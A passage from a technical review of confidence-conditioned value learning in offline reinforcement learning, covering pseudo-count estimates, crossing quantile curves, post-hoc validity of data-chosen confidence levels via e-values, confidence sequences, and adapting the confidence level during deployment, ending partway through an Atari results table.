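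The counts come from the network's last layer. Let φ(s) be the vector of features that this layer computes for state s, and let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of all the logged states. The estimate is

1/n(s) ≈ φ(s)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(s).

If every state had its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, ΦᵀΦ would be a diagonal matrix of visit counts and the formula would return 1/n(s). With shared features, it measures how well the log covers the direction of φ(s). Suppose the log contains only 100 visits to a state with features (1, 0) and 4 visits to a state with features (0, 1). A state with features (0.5, 0.5) then has an estimated inverse count of 0.25 · (1/100 + 1/4) = 0.065, equivalent to about 15 visits, even though it never appears in the log.

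These pseudo-counts can also be very large. The estimated inverse count, averaged over the log, equals the number of features divided by the number of transitions, as long as no feature is redundant. The network in the video-game experiments has 512 features in its last layer, so with a million transitions the average is 512/1,000,000. This is equivalent to about 2,000 visits per state, although hardly any screen image recurs exactly. The estimate can still rank states by familiarity, and Hong and colleagues found it useful for that, but it does not provide the n that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

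Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a level δ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Draw M pairs of inner levels (δ₁, δ₂) uniformly between 0 and δ, and compute the loss for each pair.
3. Change the network's weights to reduce the largest of the M losses.

Each update averages over several draws of δ. Apart from this sampling, the compute required is close to that of ordinary Q-learning and comparable to that of ensemble methods.

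The third step selects the target with the largest loss, whereas the count-based backup uses the largest target. For action B at δ = 0.5, the backup should give 0.614, but with M = 1 the loop fits the average of the targets over random δ₁, which is 0.519. This is roughly the Hoeffding bound for δ = 0.21, so it is still a valid lower bound at δ = 0.5 but corresponds to the wrong confidence level. With larger M, the step tends to select the target furthest from the current estimate, and the result settles between the smallest and largest targets.

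For the regularised version, the loop does follow the printed objective, so the problem is in the objective itself. When π's average value exceeds the log's, lowering δ₁ always increases the loss, because it raises the weight on a positive gap, and that weight grows without limit as δ₁ approaches 0. Ignoring the entropy term, the loss stays finite only if no policy has a higher average value than the behaviour policy, which forces all logged actions in a state to have equal values. In the two-action log, A and B would both have a value of 0.605, the average of all 410 rewards, at every δ.

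Drawing only M inner levels prevents this, because the smallest of M draws averages δ/(M + 1). The effective weight then depends on M. With M = 10 and δ₁ at that average, the factor sqrt(ln(1/δ₁)) compares with its intended value as follows:

| δ | Factor at δ₁ = δ | Factor at δ₁ = δ/11 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.73 | 2.32 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.76 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 4.9 |

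The intended penalty is more than five times as strong at δ = 0.05 as at δ = 0.9, but the effective penalty is only about 1.5 times as strong. So M looks like a computational setting but also acts as a penalty coefficient, and it shrinks the differences between confidence levels. Hong and colleagues do not include M in their table of settings. Fixing δ₁ = δ₂ = δ would remove the problem and, by the earlier induction, would lose nothing in the count-based version.

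### Separate networks, or widths computed afterwards

A simpler design would train one network for each of a few fixed levels, say δ = 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. Hong and colleagues mention this option but prefer the shared network because training on many levels may help it generalise between them. Separate networks cannot interfere with each other, and each can use its own α, as Theorem 6.1 allows. But they take several times as much compute to train and give no values between the chosen levels.

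Independent training runs also differ for reasons unrelated to δ, such as their random initial weights. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an existing algorithm, MOPO, separately at many strengths of its uncertainty penalty. Small changes in the penalty often produced very different behaviour. A single network trained on the whole range of confidence levels tends to vary smoothly with its input, so changing the level is more likely to have a gradual effect.

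When counts are available, a learner can instead compute the whole curve from two ordinary value functions. Write the width as g(δ) · w(s, a), where g(δ) = sqrt(ln(SA/δ)) contains the level and w(s, a) contains the count. For a fixed policy π, and without clipping at 0, the penalised backup is linear in g, so its solution is

Q̂(s, a, δ) = Q̂^π(s, a) − g(δ) · W^π(s, a).

Q̂^π is the plain estimate of the policy's value, and W^π is the expected discounted sum of the factors w along the policy's path, computed from the same log. In the ten-state example with 400 transitions per pair, w is 10/√800 ≈ 0.354 everywhere, so W^π is 3.54. A state with a reward of 1 at every step has Q̂^π = 10, so its bound on Q* is 10 − 3.54 · g(δ). This bound is 1.3 at δ = 0.05, as before, and 3.2 at δ = 0.5.

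This calculation gives the values at every level at once, and they cannot cross because W^π is positive. If the policy may change with δ, the best value at each level is the highest of many such lines, one per policy, and the resulting curve bends where the best policy changes. With a table, rerunning value iteration at a few levels takes little compute, so there is little reason to train a conditioned network. The argument for CCVL therefore depends on large problems, where each run takes days and the counts are only estimates.

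### What sharing a network puts at risk

The curves that a quantile network learns for different levels can cross, which is a well-known weakness. *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes this to estimating each level separately, without a constraint that links them all. It lists IQN among the designs in which crossing is especially hard to fix, because IQN's levels vary during training. CCVL inherits that design, so a user who lowers δ to get a safer bound could receive a higher one.

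Statisticians have several remedies for crossing quantile estimates. *Estimation of Non-Crossing Quantile Regression Process with Deep ReQU Neural Networks* (2022) describes sorting the estimates after training and proposes penalizing crossings during training. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses non-negative activation functions in the network so that crossings cannot occur, and applies this design to distributional reinforcement learning.

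Sorting poses a risk for lower bounds that it does not pose for ordinary quantiles. Suppose a network gives 0.55 at δ = 0.05 and 0.50 at δ = 0.10. Sorting swaps them, which raises the value at δ = 0.10 to 0.55. The sorted value can be wrong if either original bound was wrong, so its failure probability may reach 0.15. A safer correction replaces each value with the lowest value at that level or any higher δ, which gives 0.50 at both levels. This never raises a value, so it cannot invalidate a valid bound. CCVL's inner maximum over δ₂, by contrast, can raise values. If a network's output at δ = 0.05 is too high, the maximum passes the error on to the targets for every larger δ, and the backup passes it on to earlier states.

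The shared network may also be least accurate at small δ, where accuracy matters most. CCVL draws δ uniformly, so only 5 per cent of its draws are below 0.05 and 1 per cent below 0.01, although the width grows without limit as δ approaches 0. Swazinna and colleagues found a similar problem in LION, which trains one policy for a range of caution settings. Its setting λ runs from 0, which imitates the behaviour policy, to 1, which maximises estimated return. When they drew λ uniformly, the policy failed to reproduce the original behaviour accurately at λ = 0, even in a simple two-dimensional task with ample network capacity. They therefore drew λ mostly from near the two ends of the range. Drawing ln(1/δ) uniformly over a chosen interval would be a similar change for CCVL, but Hong and colleagues do not test other ways of drawing δ.

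### Continuous actions and function approximation

Hong and colleagues leave two extensions to future work: a version for continuous actions and a proof that the bounds hold when a restricted class of functions replaces the table. Neither seems to have appeared by late 2026, although several methods partly address them.

With continuous actions, a learner cannot compare every action's value, so it usually trains a second network, the actor, to propose the best one. The best action may depend on δ, as it does in the two-action log, so the actor must also take δ as an input. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same structure for policies that balance several objectives. When the policy takes the trade-off as an input, the Q-functions must too.

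Swazinna and colleagues tried such a design by giving λ to both networks of TD3+BC, an offline method with an actor and a Q-function, but could not make it work. On the datasets of an industrial control benchmark, the policy behaved the same way at every λ. They suspect that the Q-function needs stabilising, because the actor and the Q-function each learn from the other while both are changing. LION has no value function. It trains the policy on trajectories simulated by four learned models of the environment, and the learned policy's distance from the original policy did increase steadily with λ. The failure with TD3+BC suggests that extending Hong and colleagues' ideas to continuous actions may not be as straightforward as they say. This evidence is indirect, because λ weighs return against imitation and does not correspond to a probability.

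*Train Once, Get a Family* (2023) also trains a family of policies in one network. For each state, a second network chooses a coefficient that sets how conservative the policy is there. This method also has no failure probability.

Another approach would be to learn a distribution over values and read the estimate for any confidence level from it. The single-network version of Chenreddy and Delage's method comes close to this. Its network takes a random vector z as an extra input, and each draw of z gives a full set of Q-values for a state. Sorting the draws for one action gives an estimate for every δ, and the estimates cannot cross because they come from the same sample. However, like the 90 per cent ellipsoid, these levels describe only the model's own samples.

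The V* argument is a starting point for function approximation, but it needs a width that covers the error of the fitted backup at every state and action. In a table, visit counts give this width. With a network, the width would also have to include the error from the choice of function class. The construction by Liu and colleagues shows that even a valid Q̂(s, a, δ) for every δ would not always determine which policy is safe.

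## When the stated probability survives a free choice of level

A value function that takes δ as an input lets its user compare several bounds before choosing one. Hong and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any δ the user fixes before seeing the data. Their rule for picking δ during use does not meet this condition, because it computes δ from learned values that depend on the data.

### Four numbers between 0 and 1

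Several kinds of value function have an extra input between 0 and 1, and these inputs are easy to confuse:

- The failure probability δ describes how a lower bound behaves over repeated datasets.
- The quantile level in distributional reinforcement learning describes the random return. The return falls below its 0.1-quantile one time in ten.
- The expectile level τ, which UNIQ and implicit Q-learning use, sets the weights in an average. The τ-expectile minimises the squared error when outcomes above it have weight τ and outcomes below it have weight 1 − τ.
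- The posterior quantile level describes a Bayesian's uncertainty about the value itself, given one log. Percentile optimisation ranks policies by such quantiles.

Suppose an action's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that its value is 0.5, and the logged rewards also average 0.5. At a level of 0.1, the four numbers are:

| | 100 rewards | 10,000 rewards | Unlimited data |
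|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of the reward | about 0.10 | about 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expectile of the reward | about 0.25 | about 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hoeffding's lower bound | 0.393 | 0.489 | 0.5 |
| Posterior quantile of the value | 0.463 | 0.496 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes a flat prior and a normal approximation. The 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles of the reward stay 0.8 apart no matter how much data is collected, but the gap between the confidence bounds at δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.9 shrinks from 0.084 with 100 rewards to 0.008 with 10,000.

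### The smallest level at which the bound fails

Take a family of lower bounds that rise with δ. For a given log, let T be the smallest level at which the bound exceeds the true value, or infinity if no level does. The bound at δ fails exactly when T ≤ δ, so pointwise validity means that

P(T ≤ δ) ≤ δ for every δ fixed in advance.

If this holds with equality, T is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For a table of values, T is the smallest level at which the learned value of at least one state-action pair exceeds Q*. Nobody can compute T, because Q* is unknown, but T determines what happens when someone chooses the level freely.

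If the level is chosen independently of the data, the bound fails with probability at most the average level. For example, if a regulator who has not seen the log tosses a fair coin to decide between 0.05 and 0.5, the failure probability is at most 0.275.

When an analyst chooses the level from the data, the reported bound can be wrong every time. Suppose the analyst wants to show that an action is worth at least some benchmark, and reports the smallest δ at which the lower bound reaches it. If the true value is slightly below the benchmark, every such report is wrong, at any level. With Hoeffding's bound, the analyst could make a report from only about half of all logs, because the bound never rises above the average. With an exact bound, for which T is uniform, the analyst could make one from every log.

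### What nesting gives

The bounds rise with δ, so if the bound at one level holds, the bounds at all smaller levels hold too. An analyst can therefore fix a ceiling of, say, 0.2 before seeing the data and afterwards choose any level up to it. With probability at least 0.8, all the bounds up to the ceiling hold, including the chosen one. This needs no correction, but the curves must never cross. Choosing from the full range of δ means setting the ceiling at 1, which guarantees nothing.

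Choosing a level below the ceiling after seeing the data does not guarantee the smaller failure probability. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, gives an example for hypothesis tests, where T corresponds to the p-value. In the equivalent example for lower bounds, an analyst uses δ = 0.01 if the bound at that level reaches the benchmark, and otherwise uses 0.05. If the true value is just below the benchmark and the bound is exact, the analyst makes a wrong claim in 5 per cent of logs, as the ceiling of 0.05 allows. But in the 1 per cent of logs where the analyst uses 0.01, the claim is always wrong.

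In general, nesting ensures that the analyst makes a wrong claim at a level of d or below on at most a fraction d of all logs, but the fraction of claims at those levels that are wrong can exceed d.

### Counting failures at a level that varies

Koning shows that requiring the bound to fail in at most a share d of the logs for which the analyst chooses level d is too strict to be useful. Under this requirement, an analyst could not test at 0.01 and report rejections at the weaker level of 0.02. When the hypothesis is true, every such report is wrong, even though these reports occur in only 1 per cent of cases. Only tests that never reject satisfy the requirement for every way of choosing the level.

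Koning therefore averages over levels. If D is the chosen level, a failure counts as 1/D and a success as 0, so a failure at 0.01 counts five times as much as one at 0.05. Post-hoc validity requires this count to average at most 1 over repeated logs, no matter how D depends on the data. If the level is fixed in advance at δ, the average is the failure probability divided by δ, so the condition reduces to the ordinary one that the failure probability is at most δ.

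In Koning's two-level example the average is 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8, which is too high. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, gets 2.6 for a similar choice among 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, and shows that the average can grow without limit as more levels become available. The worst choice is D = T, which makes the bound fail at the smallest possible level in every log where it can fail at all. Post-hoc validity is therefore equivalent to

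E[1/T] ≤ 1.

If T is uniform, E[1/T] is the integral of 1/t from 0 to 1, which is infinite, so T violates this condition as badly as possible. An exact bound, though ideal for a fixed δ, is therefore the worst kind when δ is chosen freely. The slack in Hoeffding's bound lowers E[1/T], but not enough to meet the condition. For rewards that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, E[1/T] is about 1.2 with 10 rewards and 3.0 with 400.

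Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference*, simulated an analyst who searches for T, the smallest level at which an interval excludes the true mean. Over 1,000 trials, the average of 1/T was 7.1 for the usual interval based on the normal distribution, and below 1 for three intervals that they designed for post-hoc use. The figure of 7.1 understates the problem, because the average is infinite when T is exactly uniform, and 1,000 trials seldom include a T far below 0.001.

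Bayesian intervals can also have this problem when the level is chosen after seeing the data. For normal data and a flat prior, they are the same as ordinary confidence intervals, and Grünwald constructs a data-dependent choice of level that makes their average count infinite. A Bayesian can still interpret the posterior probability at any level after seeing the data, but only if they fully trust the prior.

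### Dividing the error among a few levels

If the analyst can list K possible levels in advance, they can correct for the choice by computing the bound for each level δ at δ/K instead. Each bound then fails with probability at most δ/K and contributes at most (δ/K)/δ = 1/K to the average count, so the K contributions add up to at most 1. This argument doesn't need nested bounds, so it also works for separately trained functions whose curves cross, provided each is valid at its own reduced level.

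For action B in the two-action log, allowing a free choice among the levels 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 lowers the bounds from 0.413, 0.516 and 0.614 to 0.348, 0.432 and 0.501. Clinical researchers use a related method, α-spending, to divide a total error probability among planned analyses. Chugg and colleagues object that it weakens every analysis and allows only analyses planned in advance.

### Bounds from e-values

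An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ when the hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

Hoeffding's inequality itself comes from an e-value. For a reward X between 0 and 1 with mean μ, and any fixed λ > 0, the quantity exp(λ(X − μ) − λ²/8) averages at most 1. Multiplying it over n independent rewards with average m̂ gives

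e(μ) = exp( λn(m̂ − μ) − nλ²/8 ),

which also averages at most 1. Discarding every candidate mean whose e-value is at least 1/δ leaves the lower bound

L(δ) = m̂ − λ/8 − ln(1/δ)/(λn).

If this bound exceeds the true mean at the chosen level D, then e(μ) is greater than 1/D. The count for a failure is therefore smaller than e(μ). Since e(μ) averages at most 1, the bound is post-hoc valid however the analyst chose D. Koning also proves the converse for tests: every post-hoc valid test that no other test improves on comes from an e-value in this way.

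The analyst has to fix λ before seeing the rewards, and the same λ must serve every level. Setting λ = sqrt(8 ln(1/δ₀)/n) makes the bound equal to Hoeffding's at one anchor level δ₀. At any other level, the deduction is Hoeffding's deduction at δ₀ multiplied by

½ · ( 1 + ln(1/δ)/ln(1/δ₀) ).

With an anchor of 0.05, the bounds for the two-action log become:

| δ | A, Hoeffding | A, e-value | B, Hoeffding | B, e-value |
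|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.524 | 0.522 | 0.320 | 0.309 |
| 0.05 | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.413 | 0.413 |
| 0.10 | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.461 | 0.458 |
| 0.20 | 0.555 | 0.553 | 0.516 | 0.503 |
| 0.50 | 0.571 | 0.562 | 0.614 | 0.562 |

At δ = 0.5, the bound for B falls from 0.614 to 0.562, and A is ahead by less than 0.001. The δ at which the preference switches from A to B rises from about 0.32 to 0.51, so part of the earlier preference for B at high δ depended on choosing δ in advance.

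The deductions grow by 2 per cent at δ = 0.01, 5 per cent at 0.2 and 28 per cent at 0.5. Chugg and colleagues call this way of setting λ "ex ante anchoring". It widens their large-sample intervals by at most 18 per cent when both the level and the anchor lie between 0.001 and 0.2. They also tried averaging the e-value over many values of λ, which needs no anchor, but this gave narrower intervals than anchoring did only when the anchor was far from the level eventually chosen.

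The table shows no loss of tightness from post-hoc validity at the anchor because Hoeffding's bound is already conservative. Compared with an exact interval, the loss is larger. For normally distributed data, Grünwald finds that an e-value interval at δ = 0.05 extends 2.72/√n on either side of the average, even with the best anchor, whereas the standard interval extends 1.96/√n.

In return, the analyst gets a limit on expected loss. Grünwald's example is a vaccine trial, after which officials may vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40 or the whole population. If the vaccine does not work well enough, these actions lead to losses of 20, 100 and 500 units. If officials take only actions whose possible loss is no more than the e-value, the expected loss from acting wrongly is at most 1 unit, even if they thought of the options after seeing the results. The guarantee does not mean that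 at most 5 per cent of the bounds reported at levels of 0.05 or below are wrong. It therefore suits someone who stakes more on a bound when δ is smaller, and is less useful to someone who wants the reported percentage to be a success rate.

### A post-hoc bound for a table of values

So far each action has had its own guarantee, but an analyst who compares A and B needs both bounds to hold. The average of two e-values is also an e-value, and it reaches 1/δ whenever either of them reaches 2/δ. Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) therefore extends the guarantee to both bounds jointly, at any level chosen afterwards. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* proves a similar guarantee for any number of hypotheses, using a more elaborate adjustment.

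The same averaging works for pessimistic value iteration. For each state-action pair, the sampled values r + γV*(s′) give an e-value for their mean, Q*(s, a). If the penalised backup of V* exceeds Q* at any of the SA pairs, the e-value there exceeds SA/δ, and the average over all pairs exceeds 1/δ. With b₀ as the Hoeffding width at the anchor δ₀, the width at level δ is

b(s, a, δ) = ½ · b₀(s, a) · ( 1 + ln(SA/δ)/ln(SA/δ₀) ).

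This width falls as δ rises, so the bounds are nested, and the induction that keeps the learned values below Q* works as before.

In the ten-state example, with 20 pairs and an anchor of 0.05, the one-step width at δ = 0.5 rises only from 0.68 to 0.70. The learned value of a state with a reward of 1 at every step falls from 3.2 to 3.0. The increase in width is small because the factor SA already makes the width insensitive to δ. A tabular confidence-conditioned value function can therefore be valid for a free choice of level with only slightly looser bounds. The guarantee still covers only Q*, and it requires real visit counts and the lowest possible value for pairs missing from the log.

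### Waiting for more data

An analyst with an inconclusive bound may also collect more data and recompute the bound, which makes the sample size depend on the data. A confidence sequence allows for this by giving one interval for each sample size, with probability at least 1 − δ that all the intervals contain the true value simultaneously.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct one for off-policy problems with a single decision per case. They imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a candidate value v for the new policy. After each logged case, with reward r and importance weight w, they multiply the wealth by

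1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − v).

The weight w averages 1 and wr averages the policy's true value, so if v is the true value, the expected factor is 1, even if the gambler sets the bets λ₁ and λ₂ using earlier cases. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, the probability that the wealth against the true value ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence sequence keeps the candidates against which the wealth has never exceeded 1/δ.

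Suppose that wr is either 0 or 2, the candidate is v = 0.4, and the bets stay at λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 0.5. Each case then multiplies the wealth by 0.8 or 1.8. If the true value is 0.4, wr is 2 with probability 0.2 and the average factor is exactly 1. If the true value is 0.6, the wealth typically grows by 2 per cent per case and reaches 20 after about 150 cases, which is enough to reject 0.4 at δ = 0.05.

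The algorithm of Karampatziakis and colleagues requires the analyst to fix δ in advance, even though the wealth against the true value is an e-value at any given sample size. The algorithm bets against the smallest value that it has not yet rejected, and that value depends on δ, so changing δ would change the bets and hence the wealth. The analyst can still choose freely when to stop. Chugg and colleagues construct a large-sample version that allows a free choice of both δ and when to stop, but its width shrinks like sqrt(ln(n)/n) instead of 1/√n.

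*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends confidence sequences to logs from a behaviour policy that keeps learning. The intervals depend on the observed variance and need no known upper limit on the importance weights. Importance sampling still requires the behaviour policy to have some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take, which excludes many common exploration rules that always take the action with the highest upper bound.

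### A band over the whole return distribution

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, leave a different choice open, namely which feature of a policy's returns to bound. Their method, UnO, bounds the cumulative distribution F(x), the probability that the policy's return is at most x, for all x at once:

1. Choose some key points among the possible returns. At each key point x, estimate F(x) by averaging the importance weights of the logged trajectories, counting a trajectory as 0 if its return exceeds x.
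2. Compute lower and upper confidence bounds at each key point, with failure probabilities that add up to at most δ.
3. Extend these bounds to all other returns, using the fact that F never decreases.

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the upper bounds on F at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The most pessimistic distribution within the band has F equal to 0.1 up to 0.25, 0.3 up to 0.5, 0.6 up to 0.75, and 1 after that. The area under this F is 0.5, and the mean is 1 minus that area, so the policy's value is at least 0.5. The median return is also at least 0.5, and the 20th percentile is at least 0.25. All three bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ because they follow from the same band.

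Chandak and colleagues tested UnO at δ = 0.05 on a diabetes simulator, a recommendation task and a navigation task. They had to run separate methods at δ/4 each for the bounds on four features to hold together. In this comparison, UnO's bound on the mean was competitive with Thomas and colleagues' truncated bound, which is specific to the mean. UnO's bound on the variance often needed a tenth of the data that an earlier specialised method did. UnO has the usual limits of importance sampling, including the curse of horizon.

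UnO's guarantee holds simultaneously across return quantiles at one fixed δ, whereas a post-hoc guarantee for a value function holds simultaneously across values of δ. With UnO, a hospital that has seen a band at δ = 0.05 can still decide to judge a dosing policy by the 10th percentile of its returns instead of the mean. But if it finds the result too low and recomputes the band at δ = 0.2, it has chosen δ based on the data, and the guarantee for a fixed δ no longer applies.

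## Changing the confidence level while acting

Hong and colleagues designed CCVL so that a policy can change δ while it acts, without retraining. The policy can raise δ if new observations suggest that it has been too cautious, or lower δ if they suggest that it has been too bold.

### Scoring each level by its predictions

During deployment, CCVL keeps a weight for each of a fixed set of δ values. Every observed transition (s, a, r, s′) gives a Bellman error at each level:

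error(δ) = Q̂(s, a, δ) − r − γ · max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′, δ).

The error is the value before the step minus the reward and the discounted value after it. The rule has three steps:

1. Add the squared error to a running total for each δ.
2. Turn the totals into weights, and draw a δ with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Take the action with the highest Q̂(s, a, δ) at the drawn level.

In the formula that Hong and colleagues print, the weight of a level is proportional to its total squared error, so the level with the worst predictions would have the largest weight. This must be a slip. They describe the squared error as a stand-in for a log-likelihood and say that they follow Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, whose method APE-V sets the log-likelihood to minus the squared error. On that reading, the weight of δ is proportional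 to

exp( −total squared error at δ ).

Suppose three levels have totals of 1, 2 and 4. The printed formula gives them 14, 29 and 57 per cent of the weight, while the version with the negative exponent gives them about 71, 26 and 4 per cent. This version has no adjustable scale, so its weights depend on the units of reward. If all rewards and values were ten times as large, the totals would be 100, 200 and 400, and almost all the weight would go to the first level.

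### Whether a small error means the right caution

The rule works only if the level with the smallest Bellman errors has the right degree of caution. But a pessimistic value function violates the Bellman equation by design, since every backup includes a deduction, which is larger when δ is smaller.

In the ten-state example, a state with a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10. Its learned value is 1.3 at δ = 0.05 and 3.2 at δ = 0.5. If deployment matches the log exactly, every reward is again 1, and the error is 1.3 − 1 − 0.9 × 1.3 = −0.87 at δ = 0.05 and −0.68 at δ = 0.5. These errors are the one-step deductions. After ten steps, the weight on δ = 0.5 is nearly 20 times the weight on δ = 0.05, although nothing unexpected has happened. The weight would move towards δ = 0.05 only if the reward fell below about 0.23.

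Randomness can have the opposite effect, making the rule favour cautious values because they vary less, whether or not they are more accurate. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and the deductions at a low δ cut the 10 to 2 and leave the 0 unchanged. With γ = 0.9, chance alone adds about 20 to the average squared error at a level with no deductions, but only 0.8 at the low δ.

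Squaring also discards the most useful information. If a policy keeps the same δ for a whole episode, the discounted errors add up to

V̂(s₀, δ) − the observed return,

where V̂(s, δ) is the highest Q̂(s, a, δ) in state s, and s₀ is the starting state. The values of later states cancel, because each appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. A negative sum therefore means that the starting value was below the return, as a lower bound should be. A sum that is positive on average over many episodes would show that the bound has failed. The squared error treats both cases alike and penalises a valid lower bound for being low.

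Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that the size of Bellman errors reveals little about the accuracy of values. With γ = 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can accompany an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The range is wide because, as with UNIQ's residuals, an error shared by all states nearly cancels in the Bellman error. A value function that is 100 too high everywhere has the same average absolute Bellman error as one that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low.

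They found the same problem in experiments with neural networks. Networks trained to minimise the Bellman error directly reached lower Bellman errors than those trained by fitted Q evaluation, but estimated values less accurately. This was true even with a million transitions from the policy being evaluated, and data from other policies made the problem worse.

Values can be wrong even when they are perfectly consistent with the logged transitions. In the smallest example that Fujimoto and colleagues give, every reward is 0 and the log contains a single transition, from state 0 to state 1. Both states are therefore worth 0, but a function that assigns C to state 0 and C/γ to state 1 has no Bellman error on that transition, however large C is. The values can be wrong because the log contains no transitions out of state 1.

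A policy that adapts during use collects new transitions, but only from the places it visits. Suppose a maze gives a reward only at the exit and moves are deterministic. Until the policy reaches the exit, a level with all values at 0 and a level with the correct values both predict every transition perfectly, so they keep equal weights. Whenever the rule draws the level with zero values, all actions tie, so the values don't direct the policy towards the exit.

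### A guarantee for levels that only rise

Because CCVL computes its levels from learned values, the guarantee for a δ fixed in advance does not cover them. A weaker guarantee is available if the learned values satisfy the backup inequality at every level in use:

Q̂(s, a, δ) ≤ r(s, a) + γ · E[ V̂(s′, δ) ] for every pair (s, a).

The proof of Theorem 6.1 in CCVL derives this inequality as a step toward bounding Q*. As explained earlier, the derivation has a gap because Q̂ depends on the log. The inequality also implies a bound, which Hong and colleagues do not state, on the return of a policy that changes δ during an episode, as long as δ never falls.

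Let δ_t be the level at step t, and let the policy take the action with the highest value at that level. The backup inequality gives

V̂(s_t, δ_t) ≤ E[ r_t + γ · V̂(s_{t+1}, δ_t) ].

Learned values do not fall as δ rises, so if δ_{t+1} is at least δ_t, replacing δ_t on the right by δ_{t+1} can only increase the right-hand side:

V̂(s_t, δ_t) ≤ E[ r_t + γ · V̂(s_{t+1}, δ_{t+1}) ].

Applying this inequality at every step, as in the proof for pessimistic value iteration, shows that the value of the starting state at the starting level, V̂(s₀, δ₀), is a lower bound on the policy's expected return, whatever rule is used to raise δ. The argument uses the inequality only for the action the policy takes, so it would also work for CCVL's regularised version if the inequality held for the highest-valued action in each state.

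The argument fails when δ falls. Suppose an episode starts in a state whose only action gives no reward and leads to the choice between A and B from the two-action log. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring any deduction for the first step, the starting value at δ = 0.5 is 0.9 × 0.614 = 0.553, which assumes that the policy will take B. If δ then drops to 0.05, the policy takes A instead. If the true values of A and B are 0.58 and 0.75, every bound in the table for δ = 0.05 and 0.5 holds, but the policy's return is 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.522, which is below the starting value. If δ instead rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the policy takes B and its return of 0.675 exceeds the starting value of 0.485.

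Becoming more cautious breaks the bound, while becoming bolder preserves it, because the starting value at δ = 0.5 relies on a plan that the cautious policy abandons. If δ falls from one level to another in state s at step t, the bound drops by at most γ^t times the difference between the values of s at the two levels. In the example, this maximum drop is 0.9 × (0.614 − 0.539) = 0.068, which reduces the starting value from 0.553 to 0.485.

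The probability attached to this guarantee depends on the highest δ that the policy may use. If a covering argument makes the widths large enough for every possible value function at that δ, the larger widths at smaller δ are also large enough. All the inequalities then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ for the highest δ. A policy that starts at δ = 0.05 and may rise to 0.5 therefore has the low starting value of the 0.05 level, but an assurance of only 50 per cent. To keep 95 per cent, it could not go above 0.05.

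CCVL's rule does not satisfy the condition. Read literally, it draws a new δ at every step, so the confidence level moves up and down even when the weights are steady. A user could instead draw δ once per episode, or allow it only to rise until the episode ends. Neither would help if the environment had changed since the data were logged, because the inequality applies to the environment that produced the data.

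The result shows only that a rising δ cannot push the return below the starting value, not that adapting improves the return. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) write that guarantees are largely an open problem for policies that use their history to discover good actions missing from the log.

### A gridworld that becomes safer

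Hong and colleagues first tested adaptation in an 8 × 8 grid with walls, lava and a goal. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and stepping into lava meant no reward for the rest of the episode. The log contained 2,500 transitions from a policy that took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction during collection, but only 15 per cent during evaluation, which made short routes near the lava more attractive.

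With a penalty coefficient of 0.2 or more, CQL was too conservative and followed the longer route that was most common in the log, while CCVL found the shorter route. At a coefficient of 0.2, CCVL's δ changed over ten evaluation episodes until its policy was less conservative.

This result is consistent with CCVL having detected the safer conditions, but does not establish that it did. As the earlier calculation shows, δ can rise even when nothing has changed, because smaller deductions give smaller errors. Hong and colleagues report only a change that favours less caution. A test in which the chance of slipping rose from 15 to 30 per cent would separate the two explanations, because the right response would then be more caution.

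### Seventeen Atari games

The main experiments used 17 Atari games and three kinds of log from DQN, an online learner. Two were random samples of 1 and 5 per cent of everything DQN recorded. The third was the first 10 per cent of its experience, when it still played badly. In a quarter of all steps, the game repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one.

Hong and colleagues compared CCVL with four other methods. REM averages an ensemble of value functions without a pessimism penalty, and CQL uses its usual fixed penalty. AEVL applies CCVL's adaptation rule to an ordinary ensemble, so it chooses between networks instead of confidence levels. Fixed-CCVL keeps the δ that had the smallest Bellman error during offline training. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results from five training runs per game, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and DQN scores 100.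 Brackets contain 95 per cent intervals.

| Method | 1% sample | 5% sample | First 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 16.5 (14.5–18.6) | 60.2 (55.8–65.1) | 73.8 (69.3–78) |
| CQL | 56.9 (52.5–61.2) | 105.7 (101.9–110.9) | 65.8 (63.3–68.3) |
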